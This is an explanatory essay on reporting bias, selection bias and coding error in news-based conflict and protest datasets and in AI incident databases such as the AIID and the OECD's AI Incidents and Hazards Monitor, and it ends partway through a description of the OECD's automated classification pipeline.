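# Reporting bias in news-based event data and AI incident databases

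## How an event becomes an entry in a news-based database

Each row in a news-based event dataset is an event that people or software extracted from news reports. The event might be a strike in Lyon, a mortar attack near Aleppo or a robotaxi collision in Phoenix, and the row usually gives its date, place and type, and the parties involved. Sociologists and political scientists have compiled such datasets for decades to study protest and war. More recently, several organisations have begun to record harms from artificial intelligence (AI) in much the same way.

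Researchers know that newspapers miss many events, but they use newspaper data mostly because the alternatives are worse or do not exist. In a review of research on protest, *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action*, Earl, Martin and colleagues (2004) note that a scholar who wants to look beyond case studies of particular movements often has no other source. Police logs may cover one city for a few years, while a national newspaper covers a whole country for a century. The review also describes earlier studies of collective action, which commonly looked only at places where such events had happened. Even a partial list from a newspaper was an improvement on those samples, which could not show why other places had no events.

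AI harms are in a similar position. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with aviation, nuclear power and drug safety, where systematic incident monitoring has improved safety. AI has no comparable system. Existing legal duties to report are narrow, and the laws do not require authorities to publish the reports they receive. Anyone outside government who wants to count AI harms therefore starts from public sources, in practice mainly the news.

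### The main datasets

Four datasets of political events recur in research on reporting bias. GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone) and ICEWS (the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, which grew out of a US defence research programme) are machine-coded, meaning that software processes very large numbers of news stories and turns sentences about who did what to whom into rows of data. ACLED (the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project) relies mainly on human researchers and covers demonstrations as well as political violence. By mid-2020 it had collected nearly one million events and was drawing on more than 8,000 sources in over 75 languages. Human coders also compile the UCDP GED (the Georeferenced Event Dataset of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden), which includes an event only if organised violence killed at least one person.

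The two best-known public collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The Responsible AI Collaborative, a US non-profit, runs the AIID, whose human editors build records from reports that contributors send in. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs AIM, which uses software to find and classify its entries.

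Their definitions overlap without matching. For the AIID, Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Under the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI incident is an event, or a circumstance or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led directly or indirectly to harm. The harms on the OECD's list are:

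- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these.

The difference matters for borderline cases. Suppose a bank clerk stops a customer from wiring money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice. Atherton and McGregor count that as a near harm, and so as an incident. Under the OECD's definitions, it looks more like a hazard because no money was lost. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

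According to Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026, and the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By mid-November, incident numbers on the AIID's front page had reached 1828, though the true total may be a little lower because editors retire the numbers of duplicates. At the start of December, AIM listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards together. In the spring, AIM held more than six times as many incidents as the AIID. Both cover the same world and probably draw on many of the same articles, so the difference must come from how the two organisations find, define and count incidents rather than from the true number of AI harms.

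### Selection bias, description bias and coding error

Selection bias means that reported events differ systematically from unreported ones. Description bias means that a report describes an event incompletely or wrongly. A coding error is a mistake that a person or program makes when turning articles into records, such as a false entry, a duplicate or a wrong category.

Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian. Selection bias occurs if reporters cover the accident in San Francisco but would not have covered it in a small town. Description bias occurs if a reporter names the wrong manufacturer or omits that a remote operator was steering. A coding error, which is not the journalists' fault, occurs if a database editor later mistakes an article about the pedestrian's lawsuit for news of another accident and creates a second record.

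Earl and colleagues treat selection and description bias as possible flaws in the news itself, which careful collection of articles cannot remove. They mention coding error only in a footnote, calling it "researcher bias". That was reasonable in 2004 for a review of mostly hand-coded protest data, but it is less reasonable for datasets coded by software.

To measure selection bias, researchers need a list of events compiled independently of the news, such as police or military logs. Few such records exist for AI harms, but vehicle crash filings are one example.

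### Low coverage is a different problem from biased coverage

Earl and colleagues warn against judging news-based data by the share of all events they contain. They argue that even a sample of 5% of events would be no problem if it represented the rest.

For example, suppose that in one year 10,000 people lose money to AI voice-cloning scams and banks' scoring software wrongly refuses loans to another 10,000. A database that records 5% of each harm holds 500 scams and 500 refusals, and correctly shows them as equally common. A second database that records 90% of the scams and 10% of the refusals holds half of all the harms, ten times the coverage of the first, but it makes scams look nine times as common as refusals.

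Low coverage still causes problems. Users can't estimate 10,000 harms from 500 entries unless they know that the database records 5% of harms. Rare harms may also be missed entirely. At 5% coverage, a type of harm that happens 20 times a year has more than a one-in-three chance of leaving no entry that year. But users can allow for low coverage by treating the count as a minimum. Unequal coverage is harder to handle because users can't detect it from the database alone.

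The reporting probability is the chance that an event of a given kind ends up in the database. Coverage is low when this probability is small, and biased when it differs between the kinds of event that someone wants to compare.

### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public AI incident database as a funnel with six successive filters. An event that fails any of them does not enter the database.

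**Detection.** Someone has to be able to notice the harm. People readily notice a collision, but they can easily miss a credit-scoring model that marks down everyone from certain postcodes, because each applicant sees only their own refusal.

**Attribution.** Someone has to recognise the harm as a failure of AI. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists, among the new AIID entries for May to July, an allegation that hiring tools from Eightfold AI secretly scored job applicants. A rejected applicant has no particular reason to suspect software. Protest research has no close counterpart to this filter, because a reporter who sees a demonstration recognises it as one.

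**Recording.** The harm has to be recorded, and the record has to survive. If a nurse overrides a diagnostic tool's wrong recommendation and writes nothing down, or a user deletes the chat in which a bot gave dangerous advice, journalists have no record to follow.

**Disclosure and reporting.** The record has to reach someone who reports it. Companies hold many of the relevant logs and often have reasons to keep them private. States also withhold information, and Mengesha and colleagues give the example of terrorism-related incidents that governments suppress in the interests of national security. Mandatory reporting adds little to the public count of incidents. Under the European Union's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to national authorities or the EU's AI Office, with no mandate to share them publicly. The laws in California and New York apply only to a handful of frontier developers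 and don't require public disclosure either. Journalists also decide at this stage what is news, and most of the research on selection bias in protest data concerns that decision.

**Capture.** The database has to pick up the report. The AIID's entries on Kosovo show how much this can depend on one person. Atherton, who edits the database, noticed reports of AI-generated media around the country's election. He then looked more closely at the local press and worked backwards, collecting incidents that outlets abroad had largely ignored. More than a dozen of the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harms occur in a country.

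The report must fall within the database's scope. For the AIID, Atherton and McGregor ask whether there is a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, a harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. Their guide excludes, for example, a case in which a company's AI programme exposed employee data through ordinary access controls, because no AI component caused the leak. It also excludes general warnings, because they describe no specific event. AIM includes some such warnings. Its entries for 1 December 2026 include a warning from Denmark's central bank about AI-driven cyber risks, which the OECD's software classified as a hazard.

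The scope filter excludes events deliberately, which makes these losses easy to misread. Earl and colleagues cite a project on public events that included parties, outdoor concerts and people handing out leaflets on their own, most of which newspapers ignore. Treating the project's results as a measure of protest coverage would make newspapers seem more selective about protests than they are. Reading every difference between the AIID and AIM as a gap in one of them would be a similar mistake.

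An event can take years to pass all six filters. One entry in the AIID's summer batch concerns a woman arrested in Maryland, allegedly based on a false facial recognition lead. The incident dates from June 2021, almost five years before the AIID gave it an incident number.

### How the filters multiply

Mengesha and colleagues write that the biases at the different stages "compound multiplicatively". The arithmetic is simple, and its results are larger than most people would guess. Let p₁ be the chance that an event passes the first filter, p₂ the chance that it passes the second given that it passed the first, and so on. The reporting probability is then the product:

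P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

The table uses invented numbers to show how two equally common harms pass through the filters. Harm A passes each filter with probability 0.8, and harm B with probability 0.5.

| Events remaining after | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Detection | 800 | 500 |
| Attribution | 640 | 250 |
| Recording | 512 | 125 |
| Disclosure and reporting | 410 | 63 |
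| Capture | 328 | 31 |
| Scope | 262 | 16 |

About 26% of harm A cases reach the database, compared with about 1.6% of harm B cases, a ratio of roughly 17 to 1. Harm A is only 1.6 times as likely as harm B to pass each of the six filters, but these differences multiply, and 1.6 to the sixth power is about 17. Harm B would have to be about 17 times as common as harm A for the two to appear equally often in the database.

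The same arithmetic limits how much improving the database can help. If the editors captured every published report of harm B, raising its fifth probability from 0.5 to 1, its overall chance of entering the database would double to about 3.1%. The database would still miss about 97 of every 100 cases, most of which dropped out before any journalist or editor could have seen them.

Cases of the same kind of harm can also differ in their chances of passing the filters, which changes the result. Suppose that half the victims of some harm are well-connected and pass each filter with probability 0.8, while the other half pass each with probability 0.2. The average at the first filter is 0.5, as for harm B, but about 13% of cases now reach the database, because well-connected victims are likely to pass every filter. Coverage is about eight times that of harm B but less representative, with about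 4,000 cases from the first group for every one from the second. An analyst who estimated the six probabilities separately across all victims and multiplied the averages would get both the total and the composition wrong.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI harms as a whole, but Mengesha and colleagues offer a reasoned ranking. They place a fatal autonomous-vehicle crash that a regulator investigates near the top, along with a shocking chatbot output that goes viral in the United States. They place a credit-scoring model near the bottom if it is used in a non-English-speaking country and its owner eventually replaces it before anyone has identified the pattern of harm. The ranking is plausible, but it is a judgement and does not quantify the gap between top and bottom, which could be tenfold or ten-thousandfold.

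The funnel also leaves out coding errors, which can add events through false entries and duplicates, whereas filters only remove them. A database can therefore hold too many records of one harm and far too few of another. Mengesha and colleagues think underreporting is so heavy that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. A lower bound is somewhat useful for learning whether a harm happens at all, or its minimum frequency. It is much less useful for learning which of two harms is more common, since one bound may be just under the true count and the other a hundred times below it.

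## Which events the news reports, and how accurately

Protest researchers have studied for decades which events journalists choose to report. In their 2004 review, Earl and colleagues group the influences on coverage into features of the event, the news organisation and the issue.

Protests are more likely to make the news if they are large, violent or close to the newsroom. Coverage is also more likely if police or counter-demonstrators turn up, an established organisation sponsors the protest, or the organisers use sound equipment. News organisations have reporters in some places and not others, so a protest has a better chance of coverage in a city with a wire service (an agency that supplies stories to other outlets). Reporters' regular beats also affect what they come across. Coverage depends too on public attention to the issue, which rises and falls. Newspapers report more of the protests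 about a subject when legislators are fighting over it.

Newspapers show similar preferences outside politics. Earl and colleagues cite studies that found newspapers concentrated on murders and other violent crimes, and on disasters that happened nearby or killed many people.

For *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets*, Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues (2023) interviewed journalists who had covered political violence. One said that attacks on security forces in Burkina Faso no longer made international headlines, even when six or ten soldiers died, because they happened too often. Another complained that international outlets paid much more attention to atrocities by Colombia's guerrillas than to those by paramilitaries or government forces. Selection for novelty causes problems for anyone who counts events from news reports, because a type of event can drop out of the news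 as it becomes more common.

News outlets cover some events only with photos or video, which a text-based dataset can't use. For a month in 2023, Shaver and colleagues monitored the coverage plans of the Associated Press, a large wire service. Of the 65 protests and similar events on its schedule, 25 were due to get photos or video but no written article.

### How much newspapers miss, and whether the gaps are stable

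The share of protests that newspapers report varies widely. In the studies that Earl and colleagues reviewed, newspapers covered close to half of all protest events in four Swiss cities and in Madison, Wisconsin, but far fewer in Washington DC and Minsk. The highest rate was 78%, for local newspapers' coverage of rallies in one study. Earl and colleagues compare this rate to acceptable response rates in national surveys. They add that criminologists study crime rates even though victims probably report some crimes less often than newspapers report protests. The survey comparison is somewhat generous because it uses the best rate for one type of event.

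For many purposes, the stability of the bias matters more than the rate. If newspapers miss the same kinds of protest to the same degree every year, researchers can still compare one year with another. McCarthy, McPhail and Smith compared coverage of Washington demonstrations in 1982 and 1991 and found that the biases stayed fairly constant. But Oliver and Maney found that the sources of bias in local newspapers changed between 1993 and 1996. They concluded that researchers should not assume stability across times, places or issues without supporting data.

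Earl and colleagues object that Oliver and Maney relied on local and regional papers. A Swiss study had found that local papers favoured large and violent demonstrations less than national papers did, but particular movements more. This is a fair reason not to apply Oliver and Maney's results to national newspapers, but it doesn't affect their main point that researchers have to demonstrate stability, which McCarthy and his co-authors did for one city in two years.

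Later research on armed conflict gives more reason for doubt, at least about comparisons between countries. *Known unknowns* (Dietrich and Eck, 2020) examined which events would be missing from the UCDP GED, the hand-coded dataset of deadly violence, if it relied on media reports alone. This was possible because the dataset also draws on other sources. The media severely under-reported events in African countries, and coverage also varied with a country's international trade and with local access to communication technology. *Unreported Realities*, a critique of media-sourced data, argues that users wrongly assume reporting works the same way everywhere. On that assumption, a bias towards cities, for example, would affect data on Syria and Iraq equally.

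### How accurate the reports are

Earl and colleagues distinguish "hard news", meaning the who, what, when, where and why of an event, from "soft news", meaning the impressions and inferences of journalists and commentators. They find that newspapers mostly report hard news accurately, and that the most common fault is omission. For instance, coverage of arrests and violence tends to displace coverage of what a protest was about. Soft news is less reliable. For example, newspapers portrayed the Million Man March, a 1995 gathering of Black men in Washington, more negatively than a rally there by the Promise Keepers, another 1990s mass movement.

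The review ends by advising researchers not to use newspaper data without examining it, but also not to condemn all of it. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't cover how large the errors are. Nils Weidmann, a political scientist at the University of Konstanz, measured some of them in *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data*, using records that the US and its allies kept during the war in Afghanistan.

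Weidmann compared two lists of events from 2008 and 2009. One was a preliminary version of the UCDP GED for Afghanistan that included only news reports. The other was SIGACTS, a military database whose authors did not write it for the public and took their locations from GPS. He found 1,077 pairs of entries that described the same deadly clash between the Taliban and Coalition forces. As he explains in a summary for Good Authority, a website on political science, he then checked the location and the number of casualties:

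- News-based entries placed only about half of the events within 15 km of the location in the military database.
- The two sources agreed on the number of casualties in about half of the cases. Where they disagreed, the news was not systematically too high or too low.

Location errors grew with distance from densely populated areas. They were smaller for roadside bombs than for gunfights, probably because more people can safely observe the aftermath of a bomb. An error of 15 km matters little when comparing provinces but could make a comparison of villages unreliable. The casualty result is evidence against the suspicion that journalists inflate death tolls to make better stories.

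The study has two limits. Weidmann checked total casualties but not who they were, because soldiers might record dead civilians as insurgents. He also could compare only events that appeared in both lists. If a news report badly misplaced an attack, he would have had trouble matching it, so the typical location error may be larger than he found.

### When reporting bias looks like cause and effect

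*Technology and Collective Action* (Pierskalla and Hollenbach, 2013) found that African areas with cellphone coverage had more political violence. Phones could help armed groups organise, but they also help witnesses call journalists, and the violence data came from the UCDP GED, which relies heavily on news reports.

Suppose insurgents carry out 100 attacks in an area with mobile phone coverage and 100 in an area without it. If the news reports 57 of the attacks in the first area and 50 in the second, a researcher will count 14% more attacks where there is phone coverage, although the true numbers are equal. This happens because phone coverage, the supposed cause of the violence, also affects whether attacks are reported, whereas random gaps in reporting would not create this pattern.

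Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, tested for this problem in Afghanistan. He coded which attacks in a military dataset, which contains almost all insurgent attacks, had appeared in the international news. Attacks in areas with cellphone coverage were more likely to be reported. Cellphone coverage seemed to increase violence when he estimated its effect from the reported attacks, but he found no effect when he used all the attacks in the military data. In the abstract, he more cautiously attributes the apparent effect only partly to reporting.

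For Africa, he had no comparable military record, so he devised a test that needs only the news-based data. It assumes that journalists will hear about an attack that kills 20 people whether or not there is a phone signal, so the deadliest events should suffer least from reporting bias. The test works as follows:

1. Sort the events by the number of deaths.
2. Take a batch of the least deadly events and estimate how strongly cellphone coverage predicts violence, using only that batch.
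3. Drop a few of the least deadly events, add the same number of slightly deadlier ones, and estimate again.
4. Continue until the batch contains the deadliest events, then compare the estimates in order.

The estimated effect of phones on violence should stay roughly level as events become deadlier if phones cause violence, but shrink if they only make it more visible. Weidmann found that the estimates shrank in Pierskalla and Hollenbach's data, and concluded that reporting bias could account for much of the original result.

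However, the estimate might also shrink because phones really do cause more small attacks, for instance by helping a few fighters arrange an ambush, but have no effect on large operations. The test can't distinguish this from reporting bias.

Hollenbach and Pierskalla replied in *A re-assessment of reporting bias in event-based violence data* (2017), showing that the result of the test depends on which estimate of deaths is used. The UCDP GED gives a best estimate and a high estimate for each event. According to their *Supplementary Appendix*, the effect of phones shrank with severity when they sorted events by the high estimate, but not when they used the best estimate. Neither estimate sorts the events well, because so many events tie. In 2008, for example, 161 events had a best estimate of zero deaths and another 164 had a best estimate of one. When they followed the same places from 2007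 to 2009, the effect generally grew with severity or stayed level, which is not what reporting bias predicts.

They also checked whether the effect of phones looked strongest far from the capital. Reporting bias should produce that pattern, because journalists presumably watch capital cities closely with or without phones. The estimates pointed weakly in the opposite direction. They concede that the prediction would reverse if phones improve reporting more in cities than in the countryside.

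Finally, they added simulated attacks to areas without phone coverage, to stand in for those the news had missed, and re-estimated the effect 1,000 times. When they assumed that the news had recorded 95% of the attacks it would have recorded with phone coverage, the estimate for 2007 to 2009 stayed above zero in 99.8% of runs. When they assumed 75%, it stayed above zero in 86% of runs, or in 66% if they scattered the simulated attacks at random. In the scenario that produced the figures of 50 and 57 in the example above, they took the size of phone coverage's effect on reporting from Weidmann's Afghan study, and at least 97% of the estimates stayed above zero.

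Checking only whether the effect stays above zero is a weak test, since it can remain positive and still be much smaller than the original estimate. Hollenbach and Pierskalla conclude only that they find no strong evidence that the relationship is "wholly an artifact of reporting bias". Weidmann had said that bias might explain much of it, and both statements could be true. His Afghan result is better supported than the findings on Africa because he could check it against an independent record. Neither side had such a record for Africa, so the argument there depended on which estimate of deaths to sort by.

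### Whether the problem is general

Reporting in Afghanistan might be unusual, so *News Media Reporting Patterns and our Biased Understanding of Global Unrest* (Shaver et al., 2022) compared several news-based datasets with administrative records from Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines, South Africa and Syria. The gaps between the datasets and the records varied with the intensity of the violence, the weapons used, the attackers and their targets. The datasets also under-reported violence that killed nobody.

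They then repeated analyses from studies in leading economics and political science journals, replacing the original high-quality administrative data with news-based data. They could not recover most of the original results. This shows that the choice of data often matters, but selection bias may not have caused every failure, because a dataset with far fewer events, or with many in the wrong place, can also hide a real effect.

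Dawkins (2021), in *The problem of the missing dead*, studied how the gaps arise. She spent 40 hours interviewing 32 journalists, humanitarian workers and human rights advocates who produced the source material on South Sudan's civil war for ACLED and the UCDP GED. She found what she calls a self-fulfilling narrative bias, in which journalists chose stories and human rights investigators chose incidents that fitted international views of what the war was about. Agencies also had their monitors focus on the places and types of violence that matched their strategic priorities.

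A dataset built from news reports shaped by one view of a war will seem to confirm that view. Adding sources may not help much if they all share it. Dawkins found that the resulting biases varied in size and direction, and she doubts that newswire data can give a precise death toll for the most volatile conflicts.

### Which AI incidents the databases over-represent

Much of what researchers say about skew in AI incident data is informed judgement, including a ranking by Mengesha and colleagues. They put fatal robotaxi crashes at the top, algorithmic bias cases that reach the courts and incidents that academics uncover in the middle, and obscure credit-scoring models at the bottom. They generally expect databases to favour sudden harms to well-resourced, vocal victims over slow, diffuse harms to marginalised ones, which fits the research on protest and war quite well.

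Figures in the same paper allow a rough comparison. Mengesha and colleagues count 1,558 reports of crashes by automated vehicles filed with the US road safety regulator for 2024 and 2025, more than the 1,460 incidents of every kind that the AIID held in spring 2026. Some crashes generate more than one report, but the AIID's total also includes deepfakes, wrongful arrests and other incidents, so the database must leave out most of these crashes. Most of the reported crashes damaged property and injured nobody. A database can therefore feature a type of harm prominently because of its worst cases while missing nearly all of the ordinary ones.

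For 2024, a language model that searched the AIID found six entries on wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, while the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, had documented two such arrests that year. For 2025, the model found 21 entries on deepfake investment scams, but the FBI's complaint centre received about 4,400 investment fraud complaints mentioning AI that year, or roughly 210 for each AIID entry.

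The AIID therefore seems to include a much larger share of known wrongful arrests than of known scams. The comparison is crude, because one entry can cover many victims and not every complaint that mentions AI involves a deepfake. The list of arrests also depends on court cases and press coverage, so it omits arrests that nobody contested. Still, the gap is large and consistent with the conflict research. Individual fraud complaints rarely make the news, but a wrongful arrest has a named victim and often leads to a lawsuit.

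### What coverage in six countries can show

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, measured how the press in different countries writes about the risks of AI. They collected English-language online articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used the language model GPT-4o to find those that described negative effects of AI. This left 12,385 articles from six countries. The model then sorted the effects into seven categories of risk. The table shows the share of each country's articles that mentioned each of three of these categories. An article could count towards more than one category.

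| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious actors and misuse | Discrimination and toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

In all six countries, the press gave the least attention to the category that includes over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to miss gradual harms like these.

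Coverage does differ between countries, but Allaham and colleagues couldn't measure selection bias without an independent list of what happened in each country. South African journalists may write more about inequality and jobs because AI does more damage there, because their readers care more, or both. Many of the articles discuss possible risks rather than particular events. The sample also leaves out paywalled articles and those in other languages, which is a serious gap for India and South Africa.

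The categories can also hide disagreement about what counts as a harm. Among US outlets, 36.1% of articles in right-leaning publications mentioned discrimination and toxicity, compared with 24.9% in left-leaning ones. The right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots they considered biased against conservatives, while the left-leaning ones wrote about mortgage algorithms that rejected applicants of colour. An incident database that drew on only one group of outlets could report a similar amount of discrimination to one that drew on the other, but describe quite different victims.

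To test the accuracy of news reports, Weidmann could check where an attack took place and how many people it killed. For an AI incident, the crucial fact is often whether an AI system caused the harm, and reporters usually have to rely on the company, the victim or a lawyer for that. Earl and colleagues warn that errors are more likely when information comes from people with a stake in how an event is portrayed. Their finding that newspapers mostly get hard news right may therefore apply much less to the cause of an AI incident than to its date.

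### Language and country

Mengesha and colleagues state that news-based databases over-represent events reported in English. This is likely, but they don't estimate how large the bias is. Counting entries by country would not measure it, because a country's share also depends on how much people there use AI. Suppose a database holds six times as many AI incidents from the United States as from Brazil. It would be representative if six times as many incidents occurred in the United States, but if both countries had the same number, an American incident would be six times as likely to be recorded.

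AI researchers would do better to follow Dietrich and Eck and compare news reports with other sources in the same country, such as court records or complaints to regulators. Otherwise, they could easily repeat the cellphone mistake. Places with better internet access probably have more AI incidents because more people there use AI, but victims and witnesses there can also reach a journalist more easily.

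## How news articles are turned into counted records

After a news outlet publishes an article, a person or a program has to decide whether it describes an event, what kind of event it is, and whether the event is already in the database. A wrong decision is a coding error, but the count also depends on what the database treats as one event, which might be a single sentence, a day of fighting or a scandal that lasted years.

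### Coding one sentence at a time

GDELT and ICEWS process the news sentence by sentence. *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events* (Wang, Kennedy and colleagues, Science, 2016) describes the method. The software splits a sentence into subject, verb and object, then assigns the action to a category in a scheme such as CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations). If John Kerry, then US Secretary of State, complains about Russia's support for Syria's president, the software records "US government, disapprove, Russian government". It can then convert the category to a number on the Goldstein scale, which measures hostility and cooperation.

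Coding articles with a program is fast and easy to repeat. Demarest and Langer (2019) point out in *How Events Enter (or Not) Data Sets* that researchers who improve the program's dictionary can rerun the program on the same articles, whereas human coders would have to start over.

A sentence on its own carries little context, so the software can count one event several times. Suppose police attack striking bus drivers in Lagos on a Monday. Tuesday's paper reports the attack, Friday's paper mentions it in a story about the injured, and a year later a feature recalls it. The software may record three attacks because each article contains a sentence saying that police attacked bus drivers. It can also record events that never happened, because its dictionaries match words that have several meanings. Demarest and Langer list sports competitions among the common false positives, since sports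 reports also use words like "attack" and "defend".

GDELT merges records that have the same actors, action and location, but many duplicates remain because articles can describe the same event differently. If one article places a protest in Cairo and another only in Egypt, GDELT keeps both records. Weller and McCubbins (2014) complained in *Raining on the Parade* that 30 articles about one event would create 30 events in GDELT, and a reader replied that matching records are merged. According to Wang and colleagues, the designers of GDELT and ICEWS never set out to remove duplicates, and analysts sometimes used repetition as a sign of an event's importance, which is reasonable for measuring attention but not for counting events.

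### The 2016 test of GDELT and ICEWS

Wang and colleagues first asked whether datasets that claim to record the same thing agree. They compared protest counts in Latin America from GDELT, ICEWS and the Gold Standard Report, a dataset that people coded by hand from local and international news. A correlation of 1 means that two counts rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

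- GDELT and the hand-coded record: 0.222
- ICEWS and the hand-coded record: 0.229
- GDELT and ICEWS: 0.317

Squaring the highest of these shows that variation in one machine-coded count accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other.

Some disagreement was to be expected because the hand-coded record focused on local events, while the designers of ICEWS were mainly interested in strategic interactions, often between states. Daily counts also make agreement harder to reach, since a protest dated one day late counts as a miss. Agreement improved when the researchers compared weekly or monthly counts. It was also better during large surges, such as the Venezuelan protests of early 2014, and for countries that appear often in the Western press, such as Brazil. The datasets could therefore show major unrest in a well-covered country, but they were unreliable for ordinary weeks elsewhere.

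The second test was whether the records referred to real protests. GDELT had 431,549 protest records up to July 2014, most with a working link to an article. The researchers filtered these by keyword and date and removed duplicates, which left 113,932 records that looked very likely to describe current protests. According to their classifier, only 49.5% of these did, and human coders who checked 1,000 records got roughly the same result. Overall, 21% of GDELT's valid links led to a report of a real protest.

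GDELT's other 79% included repeats, old protests and protests that were only planned, so they were not all invented. ICEWS did better, with about 80% of its keyword-filtered events classified as protests and fewer than 20% of its records duplicates. That 80% should be compared with GDELT's 49.5%, because both figures are for filtered records.

### Later evaluations, and the errors of human coders

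These results are now ten years old. *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records* (2026) examines GDELT's Global Knowledge Graph, which lists the people, organisations and places mentioned in each article. It compares GDELT's own records for about 192,000 articles with reconstructed ones, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (perfect match). The scores were 0.656 for locations, 0.649 for people and 0.418 for organisations. The study is a reason to remain cautious, but it doesn't update the 21% figure, because low agreement doesn't show which version is wrong and the Knowledge Graph is separate from GDELT's event records.

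Newer models can do much better than dictionary matching at some tasks. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) includes an audit in which people independently reconstructed events between pairs of countries that a model had already coded. The model's yearly scores for hostility or cooperation matched people's scores about as closely as human coders matched each other, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.76. But people found 31% fewer events, an average of 2.95 per country pair per year compared with the model's 4.28. They had limited time to search, so they may have missed real events that the model found, or the model may have split some events in two.

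Human coders also miss events. In one project on Western European protests that Demarest and Langer describe, only about 60% of events appeared in both coders' records. A follow-up project reached about 70%. In a study of UN peacekeeping reports, independent coders both identified just 18–41% of the relevant events, and the team leaders eventually had to highlight the events themselves. Coders probably overlook small events more often than those in the headlines, which would add to the news media's bias toward large events.

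### What ACLED counts as an event

ACLED's researchers read reports and code them by hand, which avoids many of the false events in GDELT, but their count still depends on their coding rules. *In Data We Trust?* (Eck 2012) gives the example of a report that fighting took place in a region over the past three weeks. ACLED recorded 21 events, one for each day, while the UCDP GED recorded one three-week event. ACLED also included non-fatal violence and violence by unidentified attackers, whereas the UCDP GED required a death and, in most cases, a named group. For Africa from 1997 to 2010, ACLED had 34,742 violent events and the UCDP GED had 11,418.

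A dataset with a broader definition of an event can still record fewer events in some countries. ACLED's definition is broader than the UCDP GED's, but for Algeria ACLED had 798 events and the GED had 2,371, so differences in sources or coding must have outweighed the difference in scope.

Eck also checked the entries for Algeria in 1997 and Burundi in 2000 against the coders' own notes. She found at least one error in 52% of ACLED's entries for Algeria and 25% of those for Burundi, compared with 5% and 2% for the UCDP GED. In one case, ACLED's coders had confused two places called Musumba and put a clash about 150 km from where it happened. More often, they had marked a location as exact when the fighting had been reported only as near a town, which made violence look more urban than it was.

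Eck works at Uppsala University, where the UCDP is based, and she could check only countries where ACLED's coders had left long enough notes. The error rates are also too old to describe ACLED today. The difference between 21 events and one is more lasting evidence because it came from a rule rather than careless work.

The choice of sources also affects which events are counted. In *Which protests count?*, Clarke (2023) compared ACLED and another ready-made dataset with a locally sourced list of protests in Egypt from January 2012 to July 2013. Both ready-made datasets over-represented large, urban, violent and political events. Clarke also checked the local list against records from two Egyptian activist groups and found that it undercounted small labour protests outside the capital.

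ACLED compared where events in its African data took place by type of source. Among events with an exact location, 56% of those from international sources took place outside large urban areas, compared with 62% from local sources and 73% from a mix of source types. Adding local sources could therefore make a conflict appear to spread into the countryside. ACLED notes that the last figure may be higher because coders may need several reports to locate a rural event. The comparison also relies on the "exact location" label, which Eck had found was often wrong.

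ACLED researchers contrasted the 6,739 civilian deaths they had recorded in Mexico in 2021 with only 28 in the UCDP GED. Öberg, who directs the UCDP, replied in *Measurement Sophistry* (2025) that the 28 came from just one of its three categories of violence. Across the relevant categories, the UCDP recorded almost 19,000 deaths in Mexico that year, more than twice ACLED's total, but could identify only 110 of the dead as civilians. It listed most of the others as unknown. Without an independent record of who the victims were, a user can't tell whether ACLED's coders had better information or were more willing to infer that victims were civilians.

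### How the OECD's monitor processes the news

AIM automates nearly all of these decisions. The OECD describes the following process, in use since November 2024:

1. **Collecting clusters.** Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that report the same happening. AIM takes the clusters tagged with concepts such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars, about 1,000 a day.
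2. **Classifying each cluster.** A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads the cluster's summary and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, then labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. **Letting the articles vote.** The models classify each article in the cluster from its own text. The cluster takes the most common label, so an "incident" becomes a "hazard" if two of its three articles look like hazards.
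4. **Adding details.** Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in fields such as country, type of harm and severity. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.
5. **Grouping similar entries.** The software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries most resemble the new one. o3-mini decides whether the new cluster belongs with any of them, and if not, AIM gains a new incident or hazard.

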